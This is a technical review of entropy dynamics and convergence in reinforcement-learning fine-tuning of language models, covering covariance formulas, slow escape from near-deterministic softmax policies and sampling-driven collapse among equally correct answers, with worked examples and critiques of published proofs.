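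Training can also create the match. If policy gradient continues from the middle row, B's probability grows, and entropy climbs from 0.95 to a peak of about 1.04 nats when B reaches 0.38. After that, B is likely enough that rewarding it lowers entropy, which declines towards zero. Entropy should rise early on when a model learns an answer that it initially gave low probability, but the rise is temporary if only one answer is correct.

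### The effect of one sampled token

The covariance describes an average over all actions, but a training algorithm works from the tokens it has sampled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated the effect of a single draw. Drawing token k with advantage A raises its own logit by ηA(1 − π(k)) and lowers every other logit by ηAπ(a). Let S(a) stand for π(a)L(a), the size of the entropy slope with its sign reversed. Then

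ΔH ≈ −ηA × ( S(k) − Σ π(a) S(a) )

For a positive advantage, entropy falls only if

π(k)(log π(k) + H) > Σ π(a)² (log π(a) + H)

and for a negative advantage, it falls only if the inequality points the other way.

The right-hand side appears because a draw also lowers the logits of the tokens the policy did not draw. If only k's logit moved, the condition would be that S(k) is positive, or equivalently π(k) > exp(−H). Since exp(H) can be read as the effective number of choices, this simpler condition holds when k is more likely than it would be if that many options were equally likely. The full condition is stricter because the right-hand side is positive for any uneven distribution.

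With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, for instance, exp(−H) is 0.389, so B passes the simpler test with its probability of 0.4. But S(B) is 0.011, below the right-hand side of 0.053. Raising only B's logit would lower the entropy, but a gradient step on B raises it because the step also lowers the logit of A, which is more likely than B.

In the example where A and B are correct, the draws combine as follows (entropy changes in multiples of η):

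| Answer drawn | How often | Advantage | Entropy change per draw | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (likely, correct) | 60% | 0.2 | −0.0316 | −0.0190 |
| B (unlikely, correct) | 20% | 0.2 | +0.0475 | +0.0095 |
| C (unlikely, wrong) | 20% | −0.8 | −0.1898 | −0.0380 |
| Average | | | | −0.0475 |

The average agrees with the covariance formula. The rows also fit the scheme in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts sampled tokens into four types. Entropy falls when a likely token is rewarded or an unlikely one is penalized, and rises in the other two cases. On this view, entropy collapses when the tokens that lower it keep outweighing the tokens that raise it.

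How much each token contributes to the entropy decline depends on the baseline. In the table, most of the decline seems to come from penalizing the wrong answer C. If the algorithm used the raw rewards of 1, 1 and 0 in place of advantages, draws of C would have no effect, draws of A would contribute −0.095 and draws of B +0.047, and the average would still be −0.047. The average is unchanged because, as Wang and colleagues prove, the entropy changes from individual draws average to zero when every token has the same advantage. Claims about which kind of token causes entropy collapse therefore hold only relative to a particular baseline.

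Averaging the single-token formula over draws gives a second way to write the policy-gradient result:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(A, S)

This equals −η Cov(log π, π × A) when the advantages in a context average to zero. In GRPO they often don't, because every token receives the advantage of its whole answer, measured against the average for the prompt. In the middle of an answer that is going well, the advantages average more than zero. Adding 0.1 to every advantage in the example raises Cov(log π, π × A) from 0.047 to 0.058, although the average update stays the same. Cov(A, S) remains at 0.047, so it is the safer quantity to compute for GRPO.

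Wang and colleagues also note that GRPO assigns no advantage to tokens it did not sample, so the covariance over the whole vocabulary cannot be computed directly. They replace it with a covariance over the tokens in a training batch. For samples from an older version of the policy, they multiply the second term by the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

Hao and colleagues use a simpler estimate for a single token. With fresh samples, and leaving out a factor for the total length of the answers, a draw of k changes the entropy in their derivation by

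−ηA × π(k)(1 − π(k))(log π(k) + H)

They reach it by ignoring changes in the logits of tokens the policy did not draw. They justify this by assuming that each token has its own independent logit, but the softmax gradient moves the other logits even then. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the estimate for rewarding A is −0.105 per unit of ηA, whereas the full calculation gives −0.158. For B, the two values are +0.105 and +0.237. The signs agree in this example, but they disagree for tokens that pass the simpler test and fail the stricter one, such as B when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

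*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* builds on this estimate but squares the factor 1 − π when it restates the formula for fresh samples. The derivation by Hao and colleagues does not produce the square. Squaring the factor leaves the sign of each token's effect unchanged but shrinks the estimated effect of likely tokens, which changes the estimated balance between tokens that raise and lower entropy.

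### When actions share parameters

Petrenko and colleagues derive a version that does not need independent logits. It uses the score function u(a), the gradient of log π(a) with respect to all the network's parameters. The gradient of the expected reward in one context is the average of A(a)u(a), and the gradient of the entropy is minus the average of L(a)u(a). A small step along the reward gradient changes the entropy by the step size times the inner product of these two gradients:

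ΔH ≈ −η E[ A(a) × L(a') × u(a)·u(a') ]

Here a and a' are two independent draws from the policy in the same context. The inner product u(a)·u(a') is the factor K from the formula by Nguyen and colleagues, applied to two tokens. Suppose a likely token and an unlikely one are close synonyms, so their probabilities tend to rise together. Rewarding the likely token then also raises the probability of the unlikely one, and entropy falls less than it would with independent logits.

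The tabular result is a special case. For a softmax with one logit per action, the inner product works out to

u(a)·u(a') = 1[a = a'] − π(a) − π(a') + Σ π(b)²

where the first term is one if the two actions are the same and zero otherwise. The other three terms vanish from the average, because each of them leaves either A or L to be averaged on its own, and both averages are zero. What remains is

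ΔH ≈ −η E[ π(a) A(a) L(a) ] = −η Cov(log π, π × A)

This is the policy-gradient covariance again.

Petrenko and colleagues also derive this form, up to a constant, with a shortcut. They assume that the scores of different actions are orthogonal (their inner product is zero) and that the length of an action's score is independent of the other factors. A tabular softmax satisfies neither condition. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the scores of A and B have an inner product of −0.36 and squared lengths of 0.24 and 1.04. The tabular formula is still correct because the extra terms cancel, but they are not guaranteed to cancel in a transformer.

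A training batch also contains many contexts, and each changes the shared weights. The same reasoning then gives the entropy change as a sum over contexts, whose terms combine the advantage from one context, the log-probability from another, and an inner product that links the two. The entropy at a given point in an answer can therefore change even if every token there has an advantage of zero.

### What the formulas assume

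The formulas for policy gradient and natural gradient rest on four assumptions, and real training violates all of them to some degree.

The derivation keeps only the first-order term in the step size η, so the formula is an approximation for small steps. In the example with two correct answers, a step of η = 1 lowers the entropy by 0.051, close to the predicted 0.047. The approximation is poor near a uniform policy. At the uniform policy, all log-probabilities are equal, so the covariance is zero for any reward. Entropy is also at its maximum there, so every step that changes the probabilities must lower it, but the formula omits this loss because it is entirely second-order.

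A small learning rate does not guarantee that the logits move little, because it scales the changes in the weights, and the change in a logit adds up contributions from billions of weights. Wang and colleagues cite learning rates of around one in a million to argue that the higher-order terms are negligible, but they would also need to show that the logits move little.

Petrenko and colleagues prove a bound that does not assume small steps. If no token's probability changes by more than 20% in either direction, the new entropy lies between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. They apply this bound to the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO, an earlier method. Clipping does not strictly enforce the 20% condition, because it removes only a token's own contribution to the gradient once its probability has moved too far, and updates for other tokens can still move it further.

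*Independent logits.* Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous theory of shared parameters is an open problem, but they expect the sum of the single-token effects to dominate when the learning rate is small. This argument covers only part of the problem, because the interaction between tokens through shared weights is also a first-order effect. Halving the learning rate halves both the direct push on a token and the indirect pushes from other tokens. In the training step that Yang and colleagues examined, many rewarded tokens did not become likelier, which is a reason to take the indirect pushes seriously.

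The policy-gradient version of the formula assumes plain gradient ascent, but most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. Adam's first step moves every logit equally far up or down. For a tabular policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, where only B is correct, that step lowers entropy by 0.022η, whereas plain policy gradient raises it by 0.017η. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* suggests that this mismatch is why its measured covariances tracked entropy only weakly. The general formula avoids this problem when it uses the actual logit changes.

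The formulas give the change in entropy within a context, and Cui and colleagues average it over the contexts that the old policy visits. This treats the distribution of contexts as fixed, but an update also changes which contexts the model reaches. Suppose a model opens with X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and its next token has an entropy of 0.2 nats after X and 1.0 nats after Y. The average entropy is 0.28 nats. If training raises the share of Y to 20%, the average rises to 0.36 nats, even though the entropy after each opening hasn't changed.

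Treating whole answers as actions removes this last assumption. The shared-parameter formula then includes the shift between contexts, with u as the score of the whole answer. But it predicts the entropy over whole answers, not the average entropy per token.

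## Slow escape from near-deterministic policies

When a policy puts almost all its probability on one action, the covariance for policy gradient is close to zero, so entropy barely changes, even if the favoured action is wrong. Theory papers call such a policy a corner of the simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the actions. The policy is slow to leave a wrong corner because a better action's logit rises at a rate proportional to that action's probability, which is tiny there.

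Two actions are enough to show how long. Suppose the better action has probability p and earns Δ more than the other. Policy gradient raises its logit at the rate p(1 − p)Δ and lowers the other logit at the same rate, so the logarithm of their probability ratio grows at the rate 2Δp(1 − p). For small p, the two actions become equally likely after a training time (steps times step size) of about 1/(2Δp). Natural gradient leaves out the probability factor and needs only about log(1/p)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the exact times are:

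| Starting probability of the better action | Policy gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 540 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 5,100 | 69 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 92 |

Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For some starting policies, exact gradient updates with step sizes up to 1 leave the policy near a wrong corner for at least C/(Δp) steps, where C is a constant. They also tried larger steps and normalized gradients, but neither worked well even in simple problems.

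### Convergence at a rate of 1/t

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* had shown that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually finds the best policy, but not how fast. In 2020, Mei and colleagues supplied a rate. For a single choice with one best action a*, their proof rests on a lower bound for the length of the gradient:

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) × (r(a*) − J)

The gradient cannot be small when the policy is far from optimal and the best action is reasonably likely. But when the best action is very unlikely, the lower bound on the gradient's length is close to zero, and no better bound exists. For example, if three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2, then for small ε the expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum, yet the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

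The rate follows in two steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, each update raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Let δ be the shortfall from the best reward, and let c be the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. Each update then reduces δ by at least c²δ²/5, which gives

δ ≤ 5 / (c² t)

after t updates. The constant c is always positive, and from a uniform start over K actions it is at least 1/K.

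Mei and colleagues also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/t. For large t and step sizes up to 1, it is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Late in training, as the policy concentrates on the best action, the other actions become rare and their logits hardly move, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as many updates. This matters little in practice because the shortfall is already small by then. The factor 1/c² is a more serious problem because it can delay learning while the policy is still far from optimal.

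### Two similar starts, two different outcomes

The earlier three-action example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much the starting point matters. Starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape the second-best action's corner, as Mei and colleagues found. A calculation for very small steps, converted to their step size of 0.4, gives the path:

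| Iterations (approximate) | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.149 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 260 | 0.007 | 0.985 | 0.008 | 0.894 |
| 2,200 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| 7,200 | 0.035 | 0.964 | 0.001 | 0.903 |
| 7,600 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.949 |

Between iterations 260 and 7,200, the expected reward rises by less than 0.01. Anyone watching the reward curve would conclude that training had finished.

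If the first two probabilities are swapped, to give 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the best action's logit grows almost six times as fast as the second-best action's, and the best action has a probability of about 0.97 after 100 iterations. In another run, with five actions and a bad start, Mei and colleagues saw policy gradient spend about 8 million iterations near a policy that always picks a suboptimal action.

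The 1/t bound is too loose to predict these times. In the slow run, the best action's probability falls to about 0.0038, so the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 3.5 million iterations, whereas the policy reaches that level in under 8,000.

### How worse actions deepen the trap

The slow run takes so long because of the worst action. Suppose the policy is near the second-best action's corner, with probabilities of 0.005, 0.985 and 0.010 for the best, second-best and worst actions. The worst action lowers the expected reward to 0.8925, slightly below the second-best action's 0.9, so the second-best action has a positive advantage of 0.0075. The best action has a larger advantage, 0.1075, but multiplying by the probabilities gives logit changes of 0.0074 for the second-best action and 0.0005 for the best. The second-best action's lead over the best action therefore grows,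 an effect Mei and Osband call self-trapping.

Close to the corner, the best action's logit rises at a rate of 0.1π(best), and the favoured action's logit at about 0.8π(worst) − 0.1π(best). The best action's logit rises faster than the favoured one's only once the best action is more than four times as likely as the worst. In the slow run this happens after about 2,000 iterations, and by then the best action is so rare that recovery takes thousands more. If there were no worst action and the best action still started one-fifth as likely as the favoured one, it would catch up in about 100 iterations.

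Self-trapping requires an action worse than the favoured one. If whole answers earn only 0 or 1, nothing is worse than a wrong answer, so a policy stuck on a wrong answer is only slow to escape. Single tokens can have values between 0 and 1, because a token's value is the chance of success after it. An opening that succeeds half the time can therefore gain probability when some other openings are hopeless, and hold back an opening that succeeds 60% of the time.

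### Exponential time in long chains

In a single choice, the delay grows polynomially as the best action becomes rarer or the reward gap narrows. Problems with many dependent choices can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed one in which exact gradients with step size η need at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

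iterations to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and γ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. The policy starts out uniform, training begins equally often in every state, and no state has more than three actions, so a bad start is not to blame.

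The construction is a chain of states. In a typical state, the policy can stop and collect about half of the maximum reward, take an action that collects about half and occasionally continues, or move down the chain, which yields almost the maximum if the policy also acts well in later states. Moving down is optimal in every state. But until the policy has learned to act well in the later states, moving down has the lowest expected reward of the three actions, so its probability shrinks. By the time the policy has learned those states, the optimal action has become rare, and its probability recovers slowly.

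If one state needs T iterations, the state two places later needs at least roughly T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if a state takes 1,000 iterations, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

The theorem requires a long horizon (γ above 0.96, so more than 25 steps) and a number of states at least proportional to the horizon's sixth power. Language generation also has many states and delayed rewards, but the theorem is a worst-case result for tabular policies. It shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. A network that shares weights might learn the same skill in many states at once, which a tabular policy cannot do.

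### Remedies and their costs

Entropy regularization adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall on this regularized objective shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, which is much faster than 1/t. In the five-action run, setting τ = 0.2 made convergence significantly faster.

The entropy bonus also changes the optimum to a policy with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ). For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.2, this policy gives the best action a probability of only 0.62 and the second-best 0.37. A smaller τ reduces this bias but weakens the guarantee on convergence speed. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a first phase or reducing it gradually, but they have only partial results for gradual reduction.

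A KL penalty is less helpful for escape. If the reference model is nearly deterministic on a wrong answer, the penalty keeps the policy there. The penalty pulls back a policy that has become more concentrated than the tilted optimum, but this pull is multiplied by the same probability factor, so it is weak when the probability is small. Suppose A and B are both correct, the reference model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and training has reduced B to 0.001. With β = 0.001, exact policy gradient takes a training time of about 45,000 to double B's probability, compared with about 130 for natural gradient.

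Natural gradient converges exponentially fast with exact gradients. However, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proved that with sampled actions it has a positive probability of settling permanently on a wrong action. Under the same conditions, ordinary softmax policy gradient converges in probability to the best action.

The reason is how fast each method concentrates probability on one action. Suppose all rewards are positive and the algorithm subtracts no baseline, so every draw raises the drawn action's logit. Natural gradient raises a favoured action's logit by at least a fixed amount per draw, however likely the action already is. The other actions' probability then shrinks geometrically, and there is a positive chance that the policy never draws them again. Ordinary policy gradient multiplies each increase by one minus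 the action's probability. The other actions' probability then falls only in proportion to one over the number of draws, slowly enough that the policy keeps drawing them. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found the same failure of natural gradient with two actions and a fixed negative baseline, which also makes every draw raise the drawn action's logit.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity* generalizes this into a trade-off, which it proves for rewards without noise. An algorithm that learns only from its own samples either converges to the best action with probability 1, but no faster than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach it. The slowness of softmax policy gradient near deterministic policies therefore partly protects against committing to an action too early.

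*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* replaces the softmax itself. The escort transform computes probabilities as

π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ |θ(b)|^p

where θ(a) is the score of action a and p is at least 1. The gradient then contains π(a) to the power 1 − 1/p in place of π(a). With p = 2, an action with probability 0.0001 has a factor of 0.01, a hundred times larger than under the softmax. With p = 1, the factor disappears, but the convergence bound for K actions grows with K^(1/p), so a small p is costly when there are many actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this term is 100,000 at p = 1 and about 316 at p = 2. In the paper's experiments, the escort transform avoided the long plateaus in random single-choice problems, a small navigation task and an image classifier. All of these are far smaller than a language model.

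Delightful Policy Gradient (Mei and Osband) keeps the softmax but multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by the weight σ(advantage × surprise / temperature). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Rare actions with negative advantages get weights near zero, so they no longer reinforce the favoured action. As the temperature approaches zero, the method drops every action with a negative advantage from the gradient.

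For this limit, Mei and Osband prove an escape bound. Let ε be the total probability outside the favoured action at the start, Δ the reward gap between the best and the favoured action, and K the number of actions. If the best action's probability is at least ε/K and the policy starts close enough to the corner, then within a time of

(4K / (Δε)) × log( π(favoured) / π(best) )

the best action catches up or the policy leaves the region near the corner. Mei and Osband describe this as logarithmic in the probability ratio, but the factor 1/ε also matters. Their condition implies that ε is at most K times the best action's probability, so the bound is at least 4/(Δπ(best)) times the logarithm. It still grows as the best action becomes rarer. The method removes self-trapping, not the slowness of rare actions. With only two actions, where there is no self-trapping, its zero-temperature version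 starts out almost exactly as slowly as policy gradient.

Their simulation fits this reading. They used rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time of policy gradient grew faster than 1/Δ, while that of the new method stayed nearly proportional to 1/Δ. They connect policy gradient's faster growth to the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues, but for small gaps the update rule implies growth of about 1/Δ², which is not exponential.

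When rewards are 0 or 1, the zero-temperature version has no benefit over policy gradient. Dropping the wrong answers then multiplies the average change in every logit by the failure rate, so the policy follows the same path as under policy gradient, but more slowly. In the example with two correct answers, A would gain on B as before. At higher temperatures, a rare correct answer gets more weight than a common one, but never more than twice as much.

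In the counterexample with shared parameters, one parameter sets the probability p of a risky action in two equally likely states. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the alternative always earns 0. Policy gradient correctly drives p to zero. The zero-temperature method ignores the draws that lose 100 because their advantage is negative, and it settles at p = 1/11, where the average reward is about −4.1. For their image-classification test, Mei and Osband first trained a network to predict one wrong digit for up to 10,000 steps, then switched to the true rewards. The longer this initial training lasted, the more errors policy gradient ended with, while their method's error stayed flat.

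### Pretrained language models

A pretrained language model starts with strong preferences, so some correct answers begin with tiny probabilities. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that learning can stall even when the model is not near-deterministic. They proved that the length of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

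6 × L × G × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the answer length and G measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. A model that spreads its probability over thousands of different wrong answers has high entropy, but its rewards hardly vary and its gradient is close to zero. A near-deterministic policy is a special case, and Razin and colleagues consider it unlikely in language models, apart from extreme cases. Low reward variance is the more relevant warning sign for a pretrained model.

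Razin and colleagues searched seven text-generation datasets for prompts with low average reward and almost no variation in reward, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many such prompts. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards of these prompts less than those of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about texts, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and its later change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers.

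Poor sampling could also explain this pattern, so they ran classification experiments in which they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained models to spread their predictions over several labels, then rewarded a label that was not among those for some examples. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as one over the reward variance for reinforcement learning, but only logarithmically for supervised training. With two reward values and a rare correct answer, the variance is proportional to that answer's probability, so this bound matches the 1/p delay in the two-action case.

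Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with larger gradients still dominate that batch gradient. On NarrativeQA, higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all failed to raise the training reward above the 0.10 reached with default settings. A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. Running that phase for 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the prompts still gave 96% of the reward that followed a full phase. These experiments used old, small models, but the gradient bound does not depend on model size.

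Sampling adds a second obstacle. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 99.2% of the time. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage of zero, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that. Natural gradient also has no signal to amplify until the model samples a correct answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many graded samples this requires. Their model generates text token by token, but training changes only a final linear layer, and each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer a probability of at least α, a variant of policy gradient can reach an error of ε with a number of graded answers proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

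(1/α + 1/ε) / m²

where m measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. When the base model is no better than random guessing, α is one over the number of possible answers, which is 10^20 for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10. The cost is then exponential in the answer's length.

Even if the only correct answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model, the tilted optimum at β = 0.05 gives it more than 99.99%. A policy that never samples this answer during training remains concentrated on wrong ones. This departure from the optimum is different from favouring one correct answer over another.

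Feedback on partial answers makes escape easier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that if a grader can check after each token whether the answer is still correct, the number of checks needed grows only linearly with answer length and at most linearly with vocabulary size. In their simulation, correct answers that started with near-zero probability stayed there when the grader scored only finished answers, but became more likely when it checked every token.

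## Sampled gradients: collapse among equally correct answers

Two correct answers that start with equal probabilities stay equal under exact gradients, but sampling separates them almost at once. Suppose a policy with one logit per answer gives probability 0.4 to each of two correct answers, A and B, and 0.2 to a wrong answer, C. A GRPO group of eight contains five draws of A, two of B and one of C. Each correct draw has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. The update adds up the advantages of each answer's draws, divides by eight and multiplies by the learning rate η, so A's logit rises by 0.24η and B's by only 0.09η. A is now more likely than B, and the next group will probably contain more draws of A than of B.

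For fresh samples without clipping, one group changes the log ratio of A to B by

(η/G) × (advantage of a correct draw) × (N(A) − N(B))

where G is the group size and N counts the draws of each answer. On average, N(A) − N(B) is G times the gap between the two probabilities, which gives the same kind of drift as the exact gradient. Chance adds fluctuations around this average. Once they have put one answer ahead, the drift tends to extend its lead.

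The formula also explains why a rare correct answer seldom recovers. B gains on A only in a group that contains more draws of B than of A, so a group with one draw of B and six of A does not help B catch up. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change. Most groups contain no draws of a very rare answer.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call this loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below 1/G. They argue that an answer missing from the group gets no logit change and loses probability as the others rise. That is true late in training, but not always early on. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and a group has three draws of A and five of C, then C's logit falls as much as A's rises. Because C is twice as likely as A, B's probability rises even though B was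 not drawn, but it still falls relative to A's.

### The theorem of collapse with probability 1

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) contains the strongest result about this process. The policy chooses among K good answers, each with reward 1, and one bad answer with reward 0. Each answer has its own logit, there is no KL penalty, and the step size is sufficiently small. Under these conditions, the theorem establishes that the probability of the most likely good answer converges to 1 with probability 1, both for GRPO with fresh groups and for REINFORCE with one draw per step and no baseline.

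The proof first shows that the probability of the bad answer goes to zero. Under REINFORCE, sampling the bad answer gives zero reward and therefore no update, while every sample of a good answer lowers the bad answer's logit. Under GRPO, every group with mixed rewards lowers that logit.

Dang and colleagues then call an update *self-enforcing* if, on average, it never lowers a good answer's logit, never raises the bad answer's, and raises the logits of likelier good answers more. Policy gradient fits this definition because its average update to an answer's logit includes that answer's probability as a factor. They also require enough noise to keep the policy from settling on a mixture of answers. As long as the leading answer's probability is below 1 − ε, the squared difference between its logit change and any other answer's must average at least a constant times ε².

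In the last step, Dang and colleagues argue that the odds against the leader, (1 − p)/p, shrink on average with every update. A positive quantity that never rises on average must converge, and the noise rules out every limit except zero.

This last step is invalid. The proof shows that the exponential of the change in the leader's log ratio over another answer averages more than 1, but that does not imply its next claim, that the exponential of minus that change averages less than 1. For example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and η = 0.1, a REINFORCE draw moves the log ratio of A to B up by 0.1 or down by 0.1, each with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Both averages are then 1.004.

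For GRPO, the conclusion still looks right. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, the average push towards the leading correct answer is about 0.33η times the difference between the two correct answers' shares of the correct probability. The push in such a group does not shrink as the wrong answer becomes rarer, so the lead eventually exceeds the noise. But only groups with both correct and wrong answers contribute, and these become rare. When the wrong answer's probability is 0.001, fewer than one group in a hundred contains it.

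Under REINFORCE without a baseline, it is less certain that the collapse is permanent. Suppose only A and B remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Drawing A raises the log ratio of A to B by 0.2η and drawing B lowers it by 1.8η, so the average change is zero. With no average drift, the log ratio never settles. The policy spends most of its time close to one answer or the other, but the favoured answer can change after a long wait. While the bad answer still has some probability, it adds a drift towards the favoured answer, but this drift fades, and the published proof does not establish that it is enough to make the collapse permanent.

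Without a baseline, sampling keeps changing the relative probabilities of correct answers even when the policy is always right. GRPO's baseline stops the policy from changing at that point.

### A simulation with three correct answers

Lochab and colleagues simulated the process with a policy simple enough to observe completely. The policy chose one of 20 tokens, three of which were correct, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. They ran each of three starting ratios among the correct tokens with five random seeds.

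When the three tokens started with equal probabilities, one came to dominate in every run, but chance decided which. The first token dominated in three runs and the other two in one each. When the starting ratio was 1.5 to 1.2 to 1 or 4 to 2 to 1, the initially most likely token dominated in all five runs at each ratio. A small initial advantage therefore outweighed the noise in this set-up, although five runs cannot rule out occasional exceptions.

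The total probability of the correct tokens stayed high, but most of the variety among them disappeared. From the 4:2:1 start, the entropy among correct tokens ended at about 16% of its maximum, a split of roughly 96%, 3.5% and 0.5%. The tilted optimum would have kept the starting ratio and 87% of the maximum entropy. From the milder start, the entropy ended at 32% of its maximum, compared with 99% at the tilted optimum.

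Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. In both, outcomes drawn early become more likely to be drawn again. But the urn usually settles at a mixture, because each added ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills. If it starts with one red and one blue ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In a softmax policy, the updates multiply the odds, so repeated updates in the same direction can put nearly all the probability on one answer.

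They also derive a drift in the log ratio that grows as the probability gap widens, and conclude that the collapse accelerates. But they treat the advantage of a correct answer as constant, when in a GRPO group of eight it falls from 1.73 with two correct answers to 0.38 with seven, and to zero when all are correct. The collapse can accelerate early, but it must slow once wrong answers are rare.

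In the same environment, an entropy bonus preserved variety only by giving more probability to wrong tokens. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* keeps the total advantage of the correct draws the same but gives the less likely ones a larger share. This kept the three correct tokens close to equally likely, with almost no loss of correctness. An equal split also departs from the tilted optimum when the reference model favours one of the three.

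### Selection bias and reinforcement bias

Sampling can lose a correct answer even with a perfect optimizer. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) studies a training process that draws N answers from the base model once. The process assigns a reward of 1 to the correct answers drawn and 0 to everything else, including correct answers it missed. It then computes the exact tilted optimum for these estimated rewards.

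A correct answer with base probability p becomes more likely only if it appears among the draws, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Gai and colleagues call this *selection bias*, since likelier answers have a greater chance of being drawn at least once. With eight draws, that chance is 94% for answer A, which has probability 0.3, and 57% for answer B, which has probability 0.1. If C has the remaining 0.6, the draws include A but not B 41% of the time, and B but not A only 4% of the time. When B is missed, the optimum for the estimated rewards is the same as if B were wrong. At β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to B's then rises from 3 to 22.

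Their other result, *reinforcement bias*, assumes that the process has found every correct answer. Each one then gains probability in proportion to its base probability. This leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, as the tilted optimum requires, although Gai and colleagues describe it as sharpening. Of the two biases, only selection bias can make a policy more concentrated than the optimum for the true rewards.

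The model also samples only once. Repeated sampling gives a missed answer further chances, but the policy may have made it rarer by then.

### Commitment to a wrong answer

The same feedback can make a policy settle permanently on a wrong answer if each draw reinforces the drawn answer too strongly. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity*, Mei and colleagues measure this with a *committal rate*. Suppose the algorithm draws the same action forever, and the total probability of all other actions falls like t^(−α) after t draws. The committal rate is the largest such α. The expected number of future draws of other actions is the sum of these probabilities. If α is above 1, the sum is finite and the policy can abandon the other actions for good. The sum is infinite at α = 1, the rate of ordinary policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline.

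Natural gradient settles on one action much faster than ordinary policy gradient. The mean squared length of its sampled update is Σ r(a)²/π(a), which has no upper limit as actions become rare. For ordinary policy gradient, it never exceeds 2. Mei and colleagues proved that without a baseline, natural gradient can settle on any wrong action, including the worst. Normalizing the length of the ordinary gradient causes the same failure.

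*Beyond variance reduction* shows that variance alone cannot explain why sampled policy gradients sometimes settle on a suboptimal action. The experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with less than 1% of the probability on the best one. It compared two baselines with equal variance, one 0.5 below the lowest-variance baseline and one 0.5 above it. With the lower baseline, most draws made the sampled action more likely, and some runs ended on the second-best action. With the higher one, draws tended to make the sampled action less likely, and all 15 runs reached the best action. The lowest-variance baseline also sometimes failed, while another baseline with a higher variance guarantees success.

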